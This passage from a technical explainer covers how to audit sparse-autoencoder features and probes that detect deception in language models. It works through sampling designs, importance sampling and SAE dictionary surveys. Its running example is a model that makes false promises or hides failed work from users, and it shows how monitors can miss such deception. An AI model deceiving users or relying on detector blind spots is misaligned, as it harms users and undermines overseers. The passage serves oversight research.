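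The mistake is common. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found unrecognised verification bias in 26 percent of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and a later review found the bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major journals.

The correction assumes that whether a silent conversation was read is unrelated to whether it was deceptive. Reviewers who start with the conversations that users complained about break this assumption and will probably overestimate how much the feature misses. The heart study may have broken it too, since doctors had reasons for choosing whom to examine. Alonzo describes a more cautious method, from Kosinski and Barnhart, which tries every possible number of sick people among the unexamined patients. On the heart data, this method gives a sensitivity anywhere from about 10 to 83 percent.

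Even with random selection, the corrected sensitivity is unstable when reviewers find few false negatives. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 400 patients have normal scans and doctors biopsy 40 of them. If none of the 40 has cancer, the corrected sensitivity is 100 percent. It falls to 87 percent with one cancer, 77 percent with two and 57 percent with five. In the paper's simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom got the definitive test, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 77 percent of the time.

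By contrast, a published heart-imaging study found 32 false negatives. Changing that count to 25 or 40 moves its corrected sensitivity of 65 percent by only 3 percentage points. An auditor who wants a stable estimate should probably plan to find a few dozen missed cases, and should not report 100 percent sensitivity after finding no missed cases.

### Reading suspicious conversations at a higher rate

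A two-phase design runs a cheap test on every item, then an expensive test on all the positives and a random sample of the negatives. In an audit, the feature serves as the cheap test and review as the expensive one.

Reviewers still spend most of their time on the negatives. In *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994) worked out the best split between positives and negatives for estimating sensitivity. For a test with 70 percent sensitivity, a 1 percent false-positive rate and a prevalence of 1 percent, positives should make up only 6.2 percent of the cases that get the definitive examination. This split requires about 11 percent fewer examinations than examining the same fraction of positives and negatives. The reduction is around half when sensitivity is 30 percent and negligible when it is above 80 percent.

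The auditor can do better by dividing the silent conversations with a second cheap signal, such as a linear probe or a small language model acting as judge. This is stratified sampling. Reviewers read the suspicious group at a higher rate, and the auditor weights each group back to its real size. If group h has N_h conversations, and reviewers read n_h of them and find k_h deceptive, then

missed cases = Σ N_h × k_h / n_h

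Suppose the second signal flags 10,000 of the silent conversations. Reviewers read 2,000 of these and find 16 deceptive ones, and they read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find none. The estimate is 80 missed cases, all in the flagged group, where the 95 percent interval is about 46 to 130. This interval implies that the feature's sensitivity is at most 77 percent. If the log contained 100 missed cases in total, reviewers reading 3,000 conversations at random would have had only a 3 percent chance of finding any of them.

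The design helps an auditor much less in showing that the feature misses little deception. A thousand clean readings among 9,989,800 unflagged conversations are compatible with about 30,000 further cases. The auditor could narrow down the total by measuring how often the second signal flags deception that the feature misses. If it flags 80 percent of such cases, the total is about 100. But both detectors may overlook the same subtle lies, so measuring the second signal on blatant ones would give too low a total. Holtman and colleagues describe a related problem in stratified medical studies. The low-prevalence group contains so few cases that researchers can rarely tell whether the test works equally well there, and tests are sometimes more sensitive where disease is more common.

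How should the auditor divide a fixed number of readings between the groups? The usual answer is Neyman allocation, which makes n_h proportional to N_h × S_h, where S_h is the standard deviation within the group. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p_h, S_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)). When cases are rare, the rule simplifies to

n_h ∝ √(N_h × M_h)

where M_h is the number of cases in the group.

If the flagged group holds 80 missed cases and the unflagged group 20, reviewers should read flagged conversations at about 63 times the rate of unflagged ones. But 94 percent of the readings still go to the unflagged group because it is a thousand times larger. Estimating the number of missed cases with a standard error of 20 takes about half a million readings this way, compared with 2 million under simple random sampling. If the second signal leaves only one missed case unflagged, reviewers need about 35,000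 readings. Improving the second signal is therefore likely to save more work than refining the allocation.

The rule requires the auditor to guess M_h in advance, usually from a pilot sample. An auditor who guesses zero for the unflagged group would read nothing there and never discover the mistake. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) uses an automatic rater's confidence scores to set the allocation when people label only part of the data. Its confidence intervals remain valid even if those scores are badly calibrated, as long as every group gets some labels. But that guarantee is asymptotic, so it offers little protection in a group where reviewers have found one case or none.

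*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) finds that sampling equal numbers from the rare and common classes is the right default when the auditor already knows which transcripts are deceptive and wants to estimate an average in which both classes count equally. If the two classes have equal variance and the rare class makes up 1 percent of the data, this is about 25 times as efficient as proportional sampling. The paper also shows that picking one fixed representative from each cluster doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. An auditor who sorts a log into topics and reads the most typical conversation in each may therefore get a biased estimate.

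Comparing the sensitivity of two features can take much less review than measuring the sensitivity of either one. Holtman and colleagues describe a design in which reviewers read only the cases that at least one of two tests picked out. If reviewers confirm 150 deceptive conversations among the firings of one feature and 225 among those of another, the second feature is 1.5 times as sensitive in that log. This ratio does not depend on how many deceptive conversations both features missed, so both sensitivities could still be below 2 percent.

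### Case-control sampling

In case-control sampling, the auditor collects deceptive and honest transcripts separately, in whatever numbers are convenient, and compares how often the feature fires on each. Epidemiologists use this design to study rare diseases, and King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended it to political scientists for studying events such as wars. Their data had 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in a single year, and only 1,042 of them were at war. They argued that keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs could save up to 99 percent of the cost of collecting new variables, with little loss of precision.

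Suppose that the auditor assembles 500 deceptive and 500 honest transcripts:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature fires** | 400 | 5 |
| **Feature silent** | 100 | 495 |

Sensitivity is 400/500, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate, the share of honest transcripts on which the feature fires, is 5/500, or 1 percent. Each uses only one column, so collecting ten times as many honest transcripts would leave both unchanged apart from chance. The odds ratio is the odds of firing on a deceptive transcript divided by the odds of firing on an honest one, (400/100) / (5/495) = 396. Multiplying a whole column by a constant does not change it either.

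Precision combines the two columns, so it depends on how many transcripts of each kind the auditor chose to collect. In this sample it is 400/405, or 99 percent. For a log with prevalence π, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, it is

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, 0.08 percent of alarms are real. As with the imperfect judge, false alarms outnumber real catches. In 10 million conversations, there would be about 100,000 false alarms and 80 real catches.

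A rarely firing feature must have a much lower false-positive rate than this, and the auditor can learn that from the log without any honest test transcripts. In the running example, 50 of the 10 million conversations were false positives, a rate of about 1 in 200,000, so 500 honest transcripts would almost certainly have produced no firings.

Deceptive test transcripts are more useful because they provide the missing estimate of sensitivity. If the running example's feature fires on 400 of 500 such transcripts, its 150 confirmed detections imply about 188 deceptive conversations in the log, of which it missed about 38. This estimate requires 500 test transcripts instead of hundreds of thousands of readings. It holds only if the test transcripts resemble the deception in the log.

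### Correcting the intercept

The same reasoning applies when the auditor uses the strength of the activation rather than a yes-or-no firing. Logistic regression models the log odds of deception as

ln(odds) = β₀ + β₁x

where x is the feature's activation, or a set of activations with one coefficient each. Collecting deceptive transcripts at a higher rate than honest ones multiplies the odds by the same constant at every value of x. Taking logarithms turns that constant into an addition to β₀ and leaves β₁ alone. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can fit the ordinary model to case-control data as if they had sampled at random, and still get valid odds ratios and standard errors.

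To recover probabilities, King and Zeng correct the intercept. With τ for the prevalence in the population and ȳ for the share of deceptive transcripts in the sample, the corrected value is

β₀ − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

In the 500-and-500 example, let x be 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it does not. The fitted intercept is ln(100/495) = −1.60 and the slope is ln(396) = 5.98. With τ at 1 in 100,000 and ȳ at one half, the correction subtracts 11.51 from the intercept. When the feature fires, the log odds are then −1.60 − 11.51 + 5.98 = −7.13, which is again a probability of 0.08 percent.

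King and Zeng also describe weighting each transcript by the ratio of its class's share in the population to its share in the sample. Weighting is more robust when the logistic model has the wrong functional form, but somewhat less efficient when the model is correct.

Both methods need τ, which is usually easy to find for wars because historians have lists of them. In a deception audit, τ is the prevalence of deception, which is unknown, and the auditor cannot use either method to estimate it. The auditor can still report precision over a range of τ. If τ lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the feature in the example has a precision between 0.008 percent and 0.8 percent.

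King and Zeng suggest collecting no more than about two to five times as many non-events (here, honest transcripts) as rare events, because each additional one adds less information. That is probably too few for a feature that almost never fires on honest text. The approximate variance of the log odds ratio is the sum of the reciprocals of the table's cell counts. In the example, the cell with five false positives contributes 93 percent of this variance, and the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio runs from about 160 to 980. Honest transcripts are easy to add when they come from a log in which nearly everything is honest.

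### Badly chosen controls

The honest transcripts are the controls, and they should differ from the deceptive ones only in being honest. King and Zeng illustrate the problem when controls differ in other ways with a researcher who compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients also sought care, found a specialist and had the right tests, so anything associated with seeking care will look like a cause of cancer.

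An auditor could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the deceptive transcripts come from a game in which a model has a secret identity, and the honest ones are ordinary coding sessions. A feature for secret identities might fire on 80 percent of the deceptive games and 1 percent of the coding sessions, an odds ratio of about 400. If it also fires on 60 percent of games in which the model told the truth, using those games as controls lowers the odds ratio to 2.7. The feature detects the game and provides little information about lying.

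King and Zeng would fix the cancer study by drawing the controls from people who had the same test and turned out to be healthy. The equivalent control here is a model that is in the same situation and has the same reason to lie, but answers honestly. The result then applies only to such situations, just as the cancer comparison would apply only to people with symptoms who seek care.

Researchers who collect sick and healthy people separately tend to pick clear-cut examples of each, which UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* calls spectrum bias. Advanced disease is easier to detect, so measured sensitivity is too high. Flagrant lies written for a test set could inflate a feature's measured sensitivity in the same way. Holtman and colleagues cite evidence that studies with separately sourced cases and controls overstate the diagnostic odds ratio about fivefold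 on average. They recommend such studies mainly for ruling out poor tests early, because a test that performs badly even under these favourable conditions needs no further study.

Controls can also be too hard. If every honest transcript is a spy novel or a discussion of fraud, the false-positive rate will be higher than in ordinary use. Such controls are still useful for showing what else activates the feature, but their false-positive rate does not apply to a whole log.

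Holtman and colleagues prefer to draw cases and controls from a single group of patients. In one pneumonia study, researchers stored blood from everyone at the start and later ran a new test on samples from 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without. An auditor with saved transcripts can similarly rerun the model on them and record its features. Finding the cases is the difficult part. If the auditor uses the feature to find them, the feature will have fired on every case, and verification bias will be as severe as before.

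### Importance sampling

Case-control sampling doesn't measure how often the test cases would occur in ordinary use. Importance sampling can estimate this if the auditor can calculate how likely each draw was. The auditor draws from a proposal distribution q, under which the rare event is common, then weights each draw to recover its probability under the original distribution p.

Let f(x) be 1 if an output x shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The rate that the auditor wants is

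μ = Σ f(x) p(x)

with the sum running over all possible outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

μ = Σ q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

This is the average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) over draws from q. The auditor can therefore draw n outputs from q and compute

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

On average the estimate equals μ, provided that q gives some probability to every output that shows the behaviour and can occur under p.

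Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to every token, and multiplying these probabilities gives p and q for a whole reply. But nobody can calculate how likely a user was to type a particular message. The method therefore works for replies to a fixed set of prompts, or for prompts that the auditor draws from a known distribution.

The variance of a single weighted draw is

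Σ f(x)² p(x)² / q(x) − μ²

The variance of the estimate is smallest when the proposal q is proportional to f × p. This proposal produces only outputs that show the behaviour, in the same proportions as the original distribution. Every draw would then have a weight of exactly μ, so a single draw would give the right answer. The auditor can't construct this proposal without already knowing μ, but can aim for one that makes the behaviour common and keeps its different forms in roughly their natural proportions.

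Now take an event with probability 1 in a million, for which plain sampling needs about 100 million draws to reach a relative error of 10 percent. Suppose a proposal raises the probability to 0.1 and keeps the forms of the event in their natural proportions. Each event then has a weight of 10^−6/0.1 = 10^−5, and the relative error of the estimate is

√((1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × n)) = √(9/n)

A relative error of 10 percent takes 900 draws, so about 1,000 draws give the same precision as 100 million without importance sampling. If the proposal distorts the proportions, the weights become uneven and more draws are needed. If the standard deviation of the event weights is three times their mean, the number rises to about 10,000.

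A common check for uneven weights is the effective sample size,

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals n when all the weights are the same. If one draw out of 1,000 has as much weight as the other 999 together, n_e is about 4.

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, illustrates importance sampling with a ten-step software project that should take 15 days if everything goes to plan. The steps have random durations, and the goal is to estimate how often the project takes more than 70 days. This happened twice in 10,000 plain simulations. Owen then made every step four times as long on average and weighted the results to correct for the change, but the effective sample size was only 4.9 out of 10,000, and a single simulation had 43 percent of the weight. Lengthening only the four steps that determine the finishing date reduced the variance to about 1/1,200 of that from plain sampling. With 200,000 draws,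 this method gave an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1 percent of the estimate. The rate in the plain simulations was about six times as high.

Long outputs make uneven weights more likely because small differences between the proposal and the original distribution add up across tokens. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that estimating a general quantity takes roughly e^D draws, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over outputs x from the original distribution p, and q is the proposal. If each token adds 0.05 to D, then D is 20 for a 400-token reply, and e^20 is nearly 500 million. A proposal aimed well at one particular event can need far fewer draws.

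The weights also matter when the auditor uses these outputs to test a feature. Suppose the proposal yields 100 deceptive replies and the feature fires on 90 of them. If the ten it misses have half the total weight, its sensitivity under the original distribution is 50 percent.

### When the proposal misses a kind of event

Suppose a model deceives users in two ways. It makes false promises in 4 out of 10 million replies and hides failed work in 6 out of 10 million, so the total rate is 1 in a million. The auditor samples from a proposal distribution in which a tenth of replies make false promises but only one in a billion hides failed work.

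In 1,000 draws, the auditor will see about 100 false promises, each with a weight of 4 in a million, and almost certainly no hidden failures. The estimate is about 4 in 10 million, with a relative standard error of about 10 percent. It looks precise, but its 95 percent interval of roughly 3.2 to 4.8 in 10 million excludes the true rate, which is more than twice the estimate. If the false promises appear in their natural proportions, the event weights are all equal, so checking them does not reveal the error.

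The formula is still unbiased, but that is little help to an auditor who runs only one audit. A single hidden failure would have a weight of 600 and push the estimate to about 60 percent. This happens in about one audit in a million, and averaging over all possible audits, including these rare ones, gives the correct rate.

Owen shows the same failure in a simple case with two numbers that vary independently around zero. The event is that at least one of them exceeds 6, which can happen in two equally likely ways. A popular automatic method shifts the proposal distribution after each round toward the events it has found so far. Over ten rounds of 1,000 draws, it settled on one of the two ways, and its estimate was about half the true probability. When the event required both numbers to exceed 6, it could happen in only one way, and the method worked.

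Monitoring the estimated variance does not protect against this. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that an auditor who stops once the estimated variance is small enough will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however badly the proposal fits the problem. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), which concerns tests of safety-critical systems, describes the outcome as an underestimate that can go undetected. Its remedy is to learn the shape of the set of failures, divide it into regions, and aim part of the proposal at the most likely point in each. It is unclear how an auditor would do this for text, where nobody knows all the ways to deceive.

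The usual approach is a mixture, with one proposal for each known kind of event. Owen mentions power grids with about 5,000 ways to fail, where a mixture can oversample each of them. The weights use the whole mixture,

w(x) = p(x) / Σ αⱼ qⱼ(x)

where αⱼ is the share of draws from proposal qⱼ. As Owen notes, this covers only the kinds of failure that people already know about.

A defensive mixture also takes a share α of its draws from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/α, so one surprising output can no longer push the estimate to 60 percent. But the mixture does little to help find the hidden events. If a tenth of 1,000 draws come from the original distribution, the auditor has 100 ordinary replies, and the chance that any of them hides failed work is 6 in 100,000. For kinds of deception that the proposal cannot produce, those 100 replies give an upper bound of 3 percent.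 Lowering that bound to 1 in a million takes 3 million draws from the original distribution, the same number as without importance sampling.

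## Surveys of feature dictionaries: which rare features exist and which are found

So far the auditor has had a deception feature to work with, which required training to produce the feature and someone to find it. Surveys of SAE dictionaries (the full set of features in each SAE) show that rare concepts often have no feature of their own, and that some of the rarest features don't seem to match any concept.

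### Dead features

In their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this definition, about 2 percent of the features in the 1M dictionary were dead, 35 percent in the 4M dictionary and 65 percent in the 34M dictionary. The researchers expected that better training could lower these shares.

Some features that meet this definition still work. If a feature fires on a share r of tokens, independently, the chance that it stays silent over 10 million of them is

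(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≈ e^(−10,000,000 × r)

| True firing rate per token | Chance of being called dead |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10^6 | 0.005 percent |
| 1 in 10^7 | 37 percent |
| 1 in 10^8 | 90 percent |
| 1 in 10^9 | 99 percent |

The deception feature in the running example fired in 200 of 10 million conversations. If each conversation has 2,000 tokens, a sample of 10 million tokens holds 5,000 conversations, and the expected number in which the feature fires is 0.1. The feature therefore has a 90 percent chance of never firing in the sample, in which case it would look dead and a researcher who discards dead features would discard it.

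The 34M dictionary has roughly 22 million dead features, and the survey can't show how many of them are merely rare. By the rule of three, a feature that never fired in the survey could still fire on up to 3 tokens in 10 million, or about 6,000 times in the auditor's log.

Other researchers use different cutoffs for calling a feature dead, so their shares of dead features are not comparable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as dead during training once it has not fired for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. An extra term in the loss then pushes the feature to help reconstruct whatever the active features leave out. A working feature that fires once in a million tokens would count as dead about 85 percent of the time, and the extra term might pull it away from its rare concept.

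Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, exclude any feature with fewer than 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens, which is a rate of about 1 in 13,000. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) doesn't count firings at all. It calls a feature alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

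### Which concepts get their own feature

Templeton and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from a concept and looking for its feature:

1. They gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token.
2. They took the five strongest and had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. A human rater read the explanations and decided whether any of them named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

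The standard was fairly strict. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, while "especially" Feynman just barely did.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features in the 34M dictionary for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

To see what decides whether a concept gets a feature, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose names that are single words with few other meanings, and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had features and rare ones did not. For each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature was slightly below one over the number of live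 features:

| Dictionary | Share dead | Live features | One over live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2 percent | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4M | 35 percent | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34M | 65 percent | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

When they divided out the number of live features, the results for the three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve. They speculate that this has to do with Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item in a collection has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary with A live features covers roughly the A most common concepts, its frequency cutoff would be proportional to 1/A.

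A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion live features, about 80 times as many as the largest of the three had. Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion too. The compute required scales with dictionary size multiplied by the amount of training data, so it would rise roughly 7,000-fold if the share of dead features stayed the same.

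This threshold is a rough guide for an audit. It is based on names that a text search can count, and even those counts contain errors, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. Deception has no name that can be counted this way. Stories about liars are common in web text, but examples of a chat model hiding failed work from a user must be very rare there, and it isn't obvious which frequency matters.

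The matching can also fail, so some concepts that seem to have no feature may have one that the search missed. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches features of image models to labelled attributes of birds and reports that match quality depends on how common the attribute is. None of the four images retrieved for purple underparts, a rare attribute, had them.

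Templeton and colleagues also note that a concept without its own feature can still be present in the SAE's reconstruction, because several common features can represent it together. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. Similarly, a feature for false statements and a feature for progress reports might together identify a model that lies about its work.

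An auditor who suspects such a combination can check it easily, since ten candidate features make only 45 pairs. Searching without candidates is much harder, because twelve million live features make about 7 × 10^13 pairs, and a huge number of those would match a small set of deceptive transcripts by chance. Larger combinations help only up to a point. When Smith and colleagues used about 20 features to detect harmful intent, the combination worked on prompts like those in its training data but did distinctly worse on new jailbreaks.

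### Training on selected data

Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on data much like the model's own training data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept's chance of getting a feature depended on its frequency in the model's data or in the SAEs' data. If the SAEs' data matters, researchers can get rare features more easily by training an SAE on more text about the rare subject.

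In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) continued training an existing general SAE on text about a particular subject. To collect that text, they searched a large corpus for passages similar to a small seed set. For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens of seed text into 13.9 million tokens. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format.

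They also tried changing the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so an SAE gains little by improving on a rare kind of text. Their alternative, the tilted loss, is

(1/t) × ln[(1/N) Σ e^(t × Lᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i, N is the number of examples, and t sets how much weight the worst ones get. Suppose that 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 10. The average is 1.009. The tilted loss is 3.2 when t is 1 and 9.3 when t is 10, so the rare example now dominates.

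The researchers listed the ten tokens that each feature most promotes in the model's output to see which words the features covered. The SAE trained on retrieved physics text covered significantly more of the rare physics tokens than one trained further on the general corpus, and the tilted loss increased the share of rare tokens further.

They also tested whether this helps with a practical task. A classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses on examples of only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers removed the features responsible and measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier handled worst. Accuracy was 76.0 percent with the general SAE and 88.5 percent with the specialised one. When they also retrained the classifier after removing the features, accuracy was 89.0 and 89.5 percent,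 respectively, so most of the specialised SAE's advantage disappeared.

Muhamed and colleagues suggest detecting deception as a use for specialised SAEs, but their experiments covered physics, toxic text, biographies and children's stories. The method also depends on the seed text. Training repeatedly on the physics seed text improved results on similar text but worsened them on physics text in another format. An auditor who uses staged deception games as the seed could easily end up with features specific to those games rather than to deception in general.

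In the test closest to a safety audit, Smith and colleagues continued training their SAEs on specialised chat data. This closed only about half the performance gap between SAE-based detectors of harmful intent and linear probes.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) covers rare subjects in another way, by adding features for a new domain to an existing SAE. *domain specific saes*, which compares several methods on textbooks, notes that Anthropic has mixed domain text into the general training set. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for training on one domain from the start, because an SAE trained on broad data spends its limited number of features on the most common patterns.

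### What a firing rate means after the data changes

Selecting the data also changes the firing rates. If a share m of the tokens comes from the selected domain, a feature's overall rate is

firing rate = m × (rate inside the domain) + (1 − m) × (rate outside it)

Suppose a feature for dangerous biology fires correctly on 1 in 1,000 tokens of biology text and by mistake on 1 in 10 million tokens of everything else. In a training set that is half biology, it fires on about 1 token in 2,000, and nearly all its firings are correct. In a general log where biology is 1 token in 100,000, the same feature fires on about 1 token in 9 million, and only 9 percent of its firings are correct.

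As in case-control sampling, both figures depend on the mix the auditor chose. Importance sampling could correct for this if the auditor knew how much more likely each passage was to be selected, but a search for similar text doesn't provide those probabilities. The auditor can more easily run the finished SAE on a random sample of the log and count again.

The training method can also change how often a feature fires. Muhamed and colleagues found that a strong tilt produces features that fire more broadly, so a feature may become less rare even if its concept is no more common. Further training also changes the encoder's weights, so a feature that keeps its number in the dictionary may no longer detect the same thing.

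In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how far selection can shift the data by comparing random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as different from each other as possible. Random sampling left the average length of the activation vectors unchanged, but the diverse samples raised it by 29 percent at 5 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on diverse samples got better scores for their automatic explanations in 79 percent of comparisons, though random samples generally gave better reconstruction. Selecting for diversity can therefore make features easier to describe while making the training data less like ordinary text.

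### Whether rare features recur

An SAE starts training from random weights. If the deception feature appears only with one particular random start, an auditor should be more cautious about treating it as something the model uses.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in the random seed used to initialize them (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and called a pair shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent of the features were shared. Across nine SAEs on the much smaller Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one SAE.

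The most frequent features recurred in all nine SAEs and the least frequent appeared in only one, but between these extremes recurrence did not rise steadily with frequency. Many features found in only one SAE fired more often than features found in all nine. Some of these unique features were also easy to interpret. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features.

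Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, give a breakdown by firing rate, also for Pythia 160M:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity to match in another run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

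The trend is clear, but the rarest group has only 127 features, and their similarities vary widely (standard deviation 0.28). Some rare features recur well. The deception feature in the running example fires about once in 100 million tokens, which makes it ten times rarer than anything in the table.

Song and colleagues explain the trend with synthetic data. They created 800 true features in ten equal-sized groups that occurred at different frequencies, then trained SAEs with room for only 80 features. The number of SAE features per group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By this formula, if the rarest group is a tenth as common as the most common one, the most common group gets about 38 of the 80 features and the rarest gets one or two. With so few features available, each training run may represent the rarest group differently or leave it out.

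Sparse autoencoders also learn rare features slowly, because these features contribute to training only when they fire. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calculates that if feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, the slowest of K features takes at least K times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. The paper proposes a training method that removes this dependence on frequency.

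More training data helps, at least for features in general. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens, using the same 0.7 standard as Paulo and Belrose. For one common type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2 percent of features matched those of the full SAE after 5 million tokens, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the full SAE's well before 50 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the same features. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would appear about five times in the smallest sample.

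Firing rate seems to be a poor predictor of whether more common features recur across seeds. Lim and colleagues found that, given one feature that recurs and one that doesn't, firing rate alone ranks the recurring one higher 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Six statistics together reach 87 percent, and the best single one is how close a feature's direction lies to its neighbours in the dictionary. These results don't conflict with the low similarity that Song and colleagues found among the rarest features, because Lim and colleagues excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times.

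Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent of the other SAEs. Unstable features fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for features that almost always reappeared. With more training, the share of unstable features fell to about 8 percent and levelled off at 10 billion tokens. But even these unstable features fire on about one token in 550, far more often than the features that worry an auditor.

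The study also shows that a feature isn't necessarily noise if it fails to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual directions of unstable features change from run to run, but together they cover much the same region of the model's activity. This is somewhat like two people using different pairs of perpendicular arrows to describe positions on the same flat sheet. If a deception feature disappears in a second SAE, an auditor could therefore check whether a combination of features there carries the same signal.

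Checking whether features recur reveals one kind of error that labels don't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic explanations of the features could still score well, but few of the features recurred across seeds.

These tests are also fairly lenient. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data in the same order for every seed. As Lim and colleagues point out, this probably makes the features easier to match.

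### Rare features that may be training artefacts

Some rare features probably don't represent any concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) discusses an "ultralow density cluster" in very wide SAEs, a group of features that fire extremely rarely, have no obvious meaning and make up most of the dictionary.

In one SAE trained on a one-layer language model, about 60 percent of features formed a cluster, each firing on fewer than 1 token in 10,000. Nearly all had almost the same encoder direction, so they were nearly copies of a single detector. Attempts to work out what it detected mostly failed, and removing the whole cluster barely affected reconstruction.

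One possible explanation is that these features are dying. A feature's weights change mainly when it fires, so as training makes a useless feature fire less often, the feature changes more and more slowly. If training stops before the feature goes silent, it looks like a detector for something very rare. Under this explanation, firing rates should keep falling, but the rates in that cluster drifted upwards late in training, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

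A second SAE trained with a different seed had a cluster of features pointing in almost the same direction. So a feature can recur across seeds and still have no meaning that anyone can identify. An auditor examining a rare feature should also check whether many other features in the dictionary share its encoder direction, and whether its firings have anything in common.

### Absence from a dictionary

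Suppose that an auditor searches a dictionary and finds no feature for some kind of deception. It may have been called dead, several common features may represent the deception together, or that training run may have missed it. The model may also represent the deception in a way that no feature in the dictionary captures. None of these possibilities means that the model lacks the concept, just as the missing boroughs did not mean that Claude 3 Sonnet had never heard of them. (A feature that does exist may still miss many cases of its concept, which is a separate problem.)

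Training more sparse autoencoders helps find features for some rare concepts, but it helps little with the rarest. If a concept has a 30 percent chance of getting a feature in each run, a single dictionary will lack it 70 percent of the time, but nine independent ones will all lack it only 4 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 percent per run, all nine will lack it 99 percent of the time. An auditor who has labelled examples of deception can instead train a linear probe on the model's activations.

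## Rating studies: testing whether a feature's description is right

After finding a candidate feature in a dictionary, an auditor then checks its label. Researchers usually show a person or a language model some texts on which the feature fires and ask whether the label fits. The answers give an estimate of precision, but the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on which texts the rater sees.

### Grading the strongest activations

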